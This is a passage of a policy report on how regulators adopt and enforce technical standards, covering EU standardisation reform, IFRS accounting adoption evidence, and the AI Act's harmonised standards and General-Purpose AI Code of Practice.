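The reference is old because Congress let OSHA adopt existing consensus standards without the usual procedure in its first two years, and the agency did so for many of them in 1971. Updating any of them takes a rulemaking, and an old rule on air tanks is rarely a priority. If an employer instead follows a newer edition that protects workers at least as well, OSHA treats the breach as trivial and imposes no fine. This is sensible, but the regulation no longer describes what inspectors enforce, and a foreign manufacturer who reads only the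 regulation would be misled.

An agency with enough staff can keep its referenced standards much more current. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new editions of the same code for nuclear plants. It adopted the 2019 edition, with conditions, in October 2022, which still left a gap of three years.

### Europe's slow standards

In the EU, missing standards are a bigger problem than outdated ones. EU law relies on roughly 3,600 harmonised standards, around 600 of them for construction products. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average to develop. Its material on the reform (European Commission, 2025) lists delays in standard-setting among the main barriers in the single market.

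The EU's security rules for wireless products show how these delays build up. The Commission adopted the rules in 2021, to apply from August 2024. EN 303 645 was unsuitable as a harmonised standard, so the Commission requested new ones in 2022. CEN and CENELEC finished the new series, EN 18031, in August 2024, when the rules were originally due to apply, but the Commission had already postponed them by a year. It did not cite the standards in the Official Journal until January 2025, and it withheld the presumption of conformity where a device lets its user go without a password.

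The standards bodies blame some of the delay on citation, the last step. In *Shaping the Future* (2025), CEN and CENELEC promise to draft faster but want the Commission to speed up citation as well. Until a standard is cited, manufacturers often have to pay an outside body to assess their products, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium).

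The Commission's fallback is to write common specifications itself and adopt them by implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. It has done this for medical tests. Since 2022, one such specification has required a first-line HIV test to give a negative result for at least 99.5 per cent of uninfected blood donors. The Commission can therefore set precise performance thresholds when it has experts to rely on.

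When Kommerskollegium wrote, ten EU product laws provided for common specifications. The Omnibus IV amendments, which the Commission proposed in May 2025, would add them to sixteen more. Kommerskollegium objects that the package does not make clear when the Commission may use common specifications or whether it must consider harmonised standards first. It is also unclear who would take part in drafting the specifications.

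A dispute over free access to standards has made the fallback, in which the Commission writes its own texts, more attractive. As of Kommerskollegium's 2025 brief, no harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC texts had gone to the Commission for citation since the EU's top court ruled on the subject in March 2024. The gap is serious for trade because these standards make European requirements match those elsewhere. If the Commission fills it with its own texts, a product that meets the international standard may no longer meet the European one.

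CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept common specifications only in exceptional cases and under clear conditions. They note that the AI Act already has an article on such specifications, similar to the one they favour in the EU's machinery law. Industry associations went further in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) and warned of a parallel structure that would undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry.

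### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation. It expects this to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, reports expected savings of €300 million a year.

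Clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests would provide some of the time savings. Companies could also use interim documents to show conformity until a full standard is ready. The Commission could make more use of technical specifications written outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. Common specifications would remain as a "targeted fallback measure".

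The largest change may be that the Commission could designate bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI and send them requests. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-source organisation, predicts that this will help software most, because many important computing standards come from bodies without official European status. The 2012 regulation already lets the Commission approve outside specifications for computing, such as the internet protocol IPv6, but only for use in public purchasing.

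The proposal would also create a centre of expertise to coordinate the Commission's work on standards and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), provide "strategic steering". Standards organisations would have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal and can change it.

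### Who objects, and why

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but argue that parts of the Commission's proposal would weaken the European standards system. Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE* (2026) reports that they fear fragmentation. Their system brings together companies, public authorities and consumers through national bodies, and a specification from elsewhere may not have gone through that process. They also stand to lose their privileged position. Their *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* proposes that they become the "central integrator" of work from outside the system. Both sides therefore expect Europe to use more outside specifications, but they disagree about who should select them.

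In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three associations representing small firms, SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcome the idea of citing technical specifications because small firms could get the presumption of conformity sooner. But they fear that the text would confine their representatives to standards that support EU laws, and that free access would be funded with the money that pays for small firms' experts. They want both common specifications and designated organisations to be used only as a last resort. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats the associations' call for stronger representation.

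ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, set out its position before the Commission published its text, and CEN and CENELEC summarise that position in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC wants timely standards without losing openness or quality, and it points out that consumers already have little representation on many national committees. It also wants clearer guidance on when Europe may outsource standardisation, and it wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for deciding whether a standard complies with EU law and fundamental rights.

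These objections are strongest where a standard decides how much risk is acceptable. A small specialist body can write a good method for measuring encryption strength in a few months. But if that body decides how risky a product can be and still go on sale, people outside it have a fair claim to be heard, and consulting them takes time.

### What would change for AI specifications

Suppose an American research institute outside the formal standards bodies had written Standard T, the invented standard requiring 200 hours of expert testing before a model's release. Today, complying with T would give a developer no presumption of conformity until a European standards body had adopted it and the Commission had cited it.

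The proposal would open three shorter routes. The Commission could use T directly as an outside specification, if T met the conditions. It could designate the institute and ask it to develop T further for European use. Or it could ask CEN and CENELEC for an interim document based on T, which developers could rely on until the full standard was ready. In each case, a foreign text could gain legal effect in the EU with much less rewriting by European committees. Shared testing methods would benefit most. A company's own safety framework would remain a poor candidate because it covers only one developer.

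Politics may work against foreign standards. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission vice-president who presented the proposal, said that Europe should not "simply follow standards designed elsewhere". If the Commission chooses which outside bodies to trust, it could choose mostly European ones.

Speed would remain a problem too. If the Commission had requested a standard on frontier safety frameworks when Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, a four-year process would deliver the standard in September 2027, when developers would be several generations past the models it was written for. For frontier AI, the interim documents and outside specifications therefore matter more than the shorter average. These would also need to be replaced quickly, and if the Commission kept to dated references, it would have to cite each new edition separately.

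## What does accounting show about adopting a standard in name and in practice?

Regulators of boilers and cars have struggled to keep every country on the same edition of a standard, but most of the world now requires listed companies to follow one set of accounting rules. A private board writes and revises these rules, called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). They determine, for example, when a company may record a sale and how it values its debts. Investors react to company accounts every day, so economists could measure what changed when a country switched to IFRS. Much of their evidence suggests that adopting IFRS did little unless enforcement also improved.

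### How a private board's rules became law

Accountancy bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973, and it issued standards that were not binding. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) took over the work in 2001 and has no power over any company. The IASB is part of the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit organisation whose trustees answer to a group of public authorities.

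International accounting standards spread quickly once the European Union (EU) made them compulsory. *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) required companies listed in the EU to use them from 2005 for consolidated accounts, which cover a parent company and its subsidiaries. The EU wanted a single capital market and accounts that investors elsewhere would accept. Australia also switched in 2005, and Canada and South Korea followed in 2011.

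In *Why Do Countries Adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?* (2009), Karthik Ramanna and Ewa Sletten compared 102 countries outside the EU. A country was more likely to adopt IFRS if its trade partners or neighbours had done so, which is consistent with the argument from network benefits. Powerful countries were less likely to adopt, perhaps because they had more authority to give up. The size of a country's foreign trade and investment made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit well with the claim that countries adopt IFRS to make life easier for foreign investors. In a 2014 paper on network effects, they found that small countries responded most strongly to adoption by others and that economic ties with the EU mattered most.

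A government that adopts an accounting standard because its partners have gains something as soon as it announces the decision, whether or not its companies' accounts improve.

### What the IFRS Foundation counts as adoption

More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2018) explains an earlier count of 144 out of 166 jurisdictions. A jurisdiction counted if it required IFRS for all or most of its domestic listed companies and financial institutions. The count did not measure whether companies complied.

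The 144 included the EU countries, which had removed part of one standard, and Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, which had copied IFRS almost word for word into national standards. They also included Macedonia, Myanmar and Venezuela, whose laws used editions from 2009, 2010 and 2008 respectively. Eighteen had no stock exchange and required IFRS only for financial institutions, and Bhutan had not yet started.

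Another 12 jurisdictions, including Japan and Switzerland, allowed IFRS without requiring it. China, India and the United States were among seven that used national or regional standards. India's standards are largely IFRS with changes, so the count left out India, which had a fairly recent version of the text, but included a country with a ten-year-old version.

Systems for enforcing accounting rules have spread more slowly than the rules themselves. According to IFAC's *International Standards* (2024), a survey by the worldwide federation of accountancy bodies, over 90 per cent of member jurisdictions used IFRS at the end of 2023. Over 90 per cent also had systems for quality assurance and for disciplining accountants, up from 80 per cent in the 2019 survey, though these systems do not necessarily work.

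### The EU's endorsement procedure

The EU regulation covers standards that the IASB has not yet written, as an undated reference would, but a new standard has no effect in the EU until the European Commission adopts it. Under the American crib statute, by contrast, a new ASTM edition becomes law unless the regulator rejects it.

Under Article 3 of the regulation, a standard must not conflict with the principle that accounts give a "true and fair view" of a company, and it must serve the European public good. It must also produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable.

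The European Commission's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005) describes the original procedure. After the IASB issues a standard, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG) assesses it. EFRAG is a private body of analysts, auditors, academics and company representatives. The Commission then makes a proposal to a committee of member states and to the European Parliament. If a qualified majority of member states agrees and Parliament has given its opinion, the Commission can adopt the standard. Since 2008 Parliament and the Council have also had a veto. The EU publishes the whole text in the Official Journal in every official language, so companies can read it without buying it.

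### The dispute over IAS 39

IAS 39 covered financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. Many European banks objected to its restrictions on hedge accounting. Suppose a bank buys a derivative to protect the value of its deposits against changes in interest rates. Rates rise and the derivative loses €10 million, while the deposits become worth €10 million more to the bank because they are a cheap source of money. The bank has lost nothing overall, but ordinary accounting records only the change in the derivative, so the accounts show a €10 million loss. Hedge accounting lets the bank report the two changes together. IAS 39 allowed this only under strict conditions, which the banks said they could not meet for a whole portfolio of deposits.

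The other dispute was about the "full fair value option", which let companies report any financial asset or debt at its market value. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had reservations. A company in trouble could report a profit this way, because its debts lose market value as lenders lose confidence in it. EU company law also barred companies from valuing all their liabilities at market value.

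The European Commission considered adopting part of the standard, exempting banks or postponing it. With the 2005 deadline approaching, it chose to remove the disputed provisions, a step known as a carve-out. It asked EFRAG for a view at such short notice that the group had no time for its usual procedure, according to EFRAG's *Adoption of the amended IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2004). The member states agreed on 1 October 2004, and the Commission adopted the shortened standard on 19 November.

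The Commission insisted that it had only cut provisions and added nothing, so it had not become a standard setter. It also pointed out that no member state's rules covered hedge accounting, so even the shortened standard was an advance. Companies using it had to state that they followed IFRS "as adopted by the EU".

The IASB narrowed the fair value option in 2005, and the European Commission dropped its carve-out of that option in November. The hedge accounting carve-out lasted much longer. In 2018 the IFRS Foundation reported that the EU still called it "temporary". Fewer than two dozen banks used it, out of 8,000 companies applying IFRS on Europe's regulated markets. In 2025 the IASB proposed a new model for reporting interest rate risk, which the banks had complained about 21 years earlier.

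The EU's edits were small, but its power to make them gave it influence over the original text. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments pressed for looser rules on valuing assets and the Commission threatened another carve-out. The IASB changed IAS 39 within days, without its normal consultation. A small country that dislikes a standard has no such influence, so it can only accept the text or edit its own copy.

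### The United States accepts the standards but does not adopt them

American companies follow standards from another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises as authoritative. The two boards agreed in 2002 to bring their rules closer together, and in 2014 they issued nearly identical standards on revenue. The SEC considered moving American companies to IFRS but never did.

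In 2004, foreign companies with shares listed in the United States still had to show how their profits would look under American rules. The SEC dropped that requirement in late 2007 for companies that use IFRS exactly as the IASB issues them. Accounts prepared under the EU's edited version did not qualify, except during a short transition. The condition gave companies that wanted American investors a reason to avoid locally edited versions.

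The United States can change its policy without consulting the countries that rely on the arrangement. In September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the commission might have to review the 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive full and stable funding.

### The same rules, different accounts

Even companies that comply fully with IFRS can report differently, because the standards offer choices. Suppose a shop buys 100 chairs at €10 each, then another 100 at €14, and sells 100 chairs at €20. IFRS lets it either assume that it sold the oldest chairs first, which gives a profit of €1,000, or use the average cost of €12, which gives a profit of €800.

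In *International Differences in IFRS Policy Choice* (2010), Erik Kvaal and Christopher Nobes examined 16 accounting choices that IFRS allows, using the annual reports of 232 large companies from Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Companies tended to keep the practices that had been normal in their country before IFRS, so an investor comparing a German company with a British one still had to adjust for national differences.

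None of the companies was breaking a rule, so only a more precise standard, not stricter enforcement, could remove these differences. AI safety frameworks leave much larger questions open, including how much risk is acceptable, so two countries could enforce the same framework strictly and still get very different results.

### What investors noticed

The main studies measured liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Better information about a company should raise liquidity because buyers worry less that the seller knows something they do not.

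Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, studied 26 countries that made IFRS compulsory, with a sample of over 3,100 companies that had to switch (Leuz, 2008, *Economic Consequences of IFRS Reporting*). They compared these companies' shares before and after the switch with those of companies that did not have to change at the time. Liquidity improved by roughly 3 to 6 per cent of its typical earlier level. The benefits appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be open with investors.

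Daske and colleagues doubted that IFRS itself caused most of the rise in liquidity when it became compulsory. Companies that had chosen IFRS years earlier did not have to change their accounting rules, yet their liquidity rose more than that of companies that had to switch. The researchers suspected that reforms of enforcement and corporate governance, which many countries had introduced alongside IFRS, also raised liquidity.

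In *Adopting a Label* (2013), the same four researchers classified companies as "serious" or "label" adopters by what else changed around the time they switched. A serious adopter might have gained new reasons to attract outside investors, started reporting profits that stayed closer to its cash flows, or drawn more attention from analysts. A label adopter changed its accounting rules and little else. Under both voluntary and compulsory adoption, serious adopters gained liquidity and paid less for capital, while label adopters did not.

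Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, tried to separate the effect of IFRS from that of the reforms around it. They used the fact that companies in a country switched to IFRS at different times, depending on when their financial year began, whereas a new enforcement regime started on the same date for all of them. Across all countries, compulsory IFRS had little effect on liquidity. The gains came from five countries that applied the EU regulation and had also substantially strengthened enforcement: Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, for example, had set up a new panel to examine listed companies' accounts.

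In a presentation, Leuz (2015) reported that adopting IFRS alone had no effect, even in countries with strong courts and regulators. Companies that faced stricter enforcement without switching to IFRS had gains similar to those of companies that faced stricter enforcement and also switched.

### How far the enforcement result holds

The reforms came so close together that researchers still disagree about how much each contributed. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, interpret the figures in the Christensen study as evidence that both IFRS and enforcement mattered. The gains also came from only five countries, all rich and with well-developed stock markets, so they are weak evidence of what an enforcement reform would achieve in Kenya or Peru.

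Liquidity is also a narrow test. Mary Barth and three colleagues reported in 2012 that foreign companies' accounts became more comparable with American ones after the companies adopted IFRS. Comparability improved most in countries with strong enforcement, but the shared text probably helped too, since strictly enforcing different national rules would not make accounts comparable.

Another difficulty is that the studies record whether a country reformed enforcement, not how well the new enforcer worked, which is harder to observe. Germany's enforcement panel failed to stop the fraud at Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. The government then gave the panel's work to the state financial regulator.

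Research outside accounting supports the broader claim that a shared text does little without enforcement. In a 2016 study, Christensen, Hail and Leuz examined EU directives on market abuse and company disclosure, which member states put into effect at different times. Liquidity rose after the directives took effect, but it rose more in countries that implemented them strictly and already had demanding securities regulation, so harmonising the rules widened the gap between countries.

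The accounting studies were possible because stock markets provide thousands of measurements a day, before and after each reform. There is no comparable measure of whether a rule on testing AI models has made them safer, so a country that adopted such a rule in name only would be harder to identify.

### Sustainability standards

The IFRS Foundation is now trying to repeat its success with sustainability reports. Its International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks that could affect a company's finances, and IFRS S2 covers climate.

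For the ISSB standards, the IFRS Foundation grades how fully jurisdictions adopt. In June 2025 it reported that 36 jurisdictions had adopted or used the standards or were finalising plans to do so (IFRS Foundation, 2025). Of the 17 with final policies that it had profiled in full, 14 aimed to adopt the standards fully, two aimed to adopt only the climate requirements, and one aimed to use part of the text. By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards on a voluntary or compulsory basis and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026).

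National versions already differ. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) describes most of these changes:

| Jurisdiction | What it did with the text |
|---|---|
| Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore | Adopted it unchanged |
| Australia | Removed references to industry-specific climate metrics |
| Jordan | Made the climate parts compulsory and the rest optional |
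| Mexico | Kept the text and added compulsory outside assurance |
| United Kingdom | Removed the extra time that the standards give new users |
| China | Added companies' effects on people and the planet |

The last change affects the purpose of the reports. The ISSB asks only about matters that could affect a company's finances, while China, like the EU in its own standards, also asks how the company affects the world around it. In April 2026 EU regulators suggested aligning their standards more closely with the ISSB's. French business groups objected that financial topics would then count for more, and the regulators dropped the idea within weeks.

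Countries can also weaken a requirement after adopting it. Brazil was one of the first to adopt the standards and had made them compulsory for listed companies from January 2026. In June its securities regulator switched to "comply or explain", so a company may now ignore the standards if it gives reasons. South Korea instead expanded its requirement in July, lowering the size at which listed companies must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won in assets to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices.

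There are early signs of label adoption in sustainability reporting. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants consulted 44 accountants, finance professionals and other experts about Asia and the Pacific, where adoption of the reporting standards has gone furthest. It found that many companies still treat the reports largely as a compliance exercise and do not consistently use the data to assess risks (Umesh, 2026, *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*). The sample is too small to represent the region, but the finding fits the accounting evidence.

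Countries also differ in whether they require outside checks on the reports, known as assurance. Costa Rica has adopted both standards, but IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting website, lists no plan for compulsory assurance there. Ethiopia's proposal would phase it in from 2029, and Mexico requires it. If the pattern from accounting holds, investors should notice a bigger change in Mexico than in Costa Rica.

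## How has the EU given legal force to AI standards?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives legal effect to documents that mostly did not exist at the time. By contrast, a private board had already written the international accounting standards when the EU made them compulsory. The act relies on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For general-purpose models, companies can rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist.

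### What a company gains by following each text

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems and general-purpose models that follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal are presumed to comply with the Act, so public authorities must prove that they do not.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

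Both articles give providers the same options for proving compliance. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Until such a standard appears, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and a board of member state representatives assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission and the board confirmed that the GPAI Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 2024 text of Article 56 also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, an option listed in a Portuguese government guide, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. The article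 does not attach a presumption of conformity to that approval.

If the hypothetical Standard T became a harmonised standard for models with systemic risk, a developer that followed it would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove any shortcoming. A developer that follows the Code has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but must still make that argument. According to the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The presumption is not conclusive either, so the legal difference is who has the burden of proof.

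The practical difference is smaller. The European Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign the Code adhere to it, which should mean less paperwork and more predictability for them. The Commission could change this enforcement policy without amending the act, but Article 101 requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### EN 18286, from request to citation

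The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. The dates come from the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards by April 2025 |
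| October 2024 | The standards bodies approve the quality management standard as a project |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry on the draft opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

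The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text. The standards bodies approved this project 17 months later. During the enquiry, national standards bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen other organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC, could also comment. The whole process took three years and five months, well below the EU average of six years, but the standard still missed both deadlines.

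EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. A company that sells hiring software, for example, needs written procedures for designing and testing the software, managing data, monitoring it after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. It must also decide who is accountable for each task. Providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management, but an outside body must examine it for some biometric systems.

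It was not obvious that a quality management standard could confer the presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the 2024 text of Article 40 ties the presumption to Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. The European Commission also mentioned Articles 9 to 15 when it described the presumption in its revised request. Quality management falls under Article 17, which places a duty on the provider. During the enquiry, Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption for that article. By citing EN 18286, the Commission has indicated that it does, although a court could still disagree.

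The presumption covers only one part of what the hiring software company must prove. The company must still show, without a harmonised standard to rely on, that its software is accurate enough and that a person can oversee it properly.

### Why the international standard was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 came out almost three years before the Commission cited EN 18286. Adopting the ISO standard would have saved time and given companies the same requirements in Europe as elsewhere. The Commission says that European standards build on international ones where possible, but that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires.

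One of these definitions is that of risk. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on people but lets the company choose its own objectives and controls. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave that kind of choice to the provider. In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act.

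The European standard includes annexes that match it to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. A company in Japan or Brazil that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse much of its work, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption of conformity in the EU.

### How late standards postponed the law

The European Commission requested standards in ten areas. EN 18286 covers one of them, and European Parliament staff reported in October 2026 that the rest were still in development. The missing standards cover:

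- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards and make them available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes how the openness of the two bodies' work on AI has since become a separate issue.

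Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case that took too long. The standards bodies' progress would then have partly determined when the duties took effect. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned for those products.

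Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The member states' approval came less than five weeks before the duties would have applied. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

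Companies did not legally need standards to comply, and the Commission could have written common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. But legislators decided that enforcing the duties without standards would be too burdensome. The standards bodies' delay therefore had much the same effect as suspending the law, which they have no power to do.

The new dates may also be tight. EN 18286 was cited 349 days after its enquiry opened. At that pace, a draft's enquiry would have to open by about 18 December 2026 for the standard to gain the presumption of conformity before 2 December 2027.

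### What the Code demands of frontier developers

The GPAI Code took much less time. Drafting began in July 2024, and the Code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Thirteen independent experts led the work. They held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants and received over 1,600 written submissions.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The first is to adopt a safety framework. Anthropic started this practice voluntarily in 2023, and the code makes it a way of proving compliance with EU law.

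The framework must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, and the developer must estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The developer must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

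Before release, the developer must assess at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it runs state-of-the-art tests, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainties such as capabilities the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

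By the time it releases a model, the developer must give the AI Office a report justifying the decision to do so. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If no independent evaluator took part in the testing, the developer must explain why. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

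The duties continue after release. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally may not hold up publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They must also report serious incidents quickly:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
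|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. An official can check whether a report arrived on time, just as a CPSC laboratory can measure a gap in a crib. But the Code does not specify the most important threshold, which is how much risk is acceptable. Each developer sets its own criteria and has to justify them to the AI Office, so two developers could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

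Much of the Code will change without amendment. Signatories commit to "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. This resembles an undated reference to the developers' own practice. It keeps the Code current but gives the supervised companies some influence over the benchmark. If they all tested less thoroughly, the AI Office would find it harder to show that one of them had fallen short.

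The Code also gives some weight to documents from outside Europe. Developers can rely on international standards where these address the same matters. Their reports must explain how far their security measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting AI models, which the Code gives as an example. RAND's recommendations are not binding, but a developer that signs the Code has a reason to compare its security with them.

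Some of the wording in the EU GPAI Code of Practice is still unclear. Commitment 8 requires a developer to make particular people and bodies responsible for managing risk. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment with a checklist for companies.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later Commission list has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as several small firms for which the safety chapter is probably irrelevant. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

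Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews reported in July 2025. The Commission replies that the Code adds no obligations. Kaplan has a point about the detail, because Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators or a six-monthly report. But Meta does not have to do those things if it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way and persuades the Commission that it has. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

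A company that refuses to sign therefore has the same legal duties but must do more work to prove that it meets them. Signing takes less work for frontier developers that already publish safety frameworks, which may explain why most of the leading American ones signed.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. During that year the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

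Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

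These powers enforce the act, while the Code remains voluntary. A signatory that misses the six-monthly update has not automatically broken the law, but it has weakened its evidence of compliance. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mainly used technical discussions with companies, expects to continue them, and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

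### No standard for frontier models yet

Work on a harmonised standard for general-purpose models has not formally begun. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not sent a request to the standards bodies as of October 2026. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code first.

Waiting has advantages because evaluation methods are changing quickly and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, while a standard that followed the path of EN 18286 would take far longer. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the standard in mid-2030. Until then, no frontier developer can use a harmonised standard to gain the presumption of conformity with its Article 55 duties, however closely it follows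 the Code.

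## How have US lawmakers and courts used voluntary AI standards?

The EU has one code for frontier developers and an office that judges whether they follow it, but American legislators have no such code to cite. Several states have referred to voluntary standards anyway, often without naming any, and the legal benefit of following the same standard varies from state to state. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, compares five of these states. Illinois has since become the sixth.

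| State | What the law refers to | Form of reference |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York | National and international standards and industry best practices, none by name | Duty to disclose |
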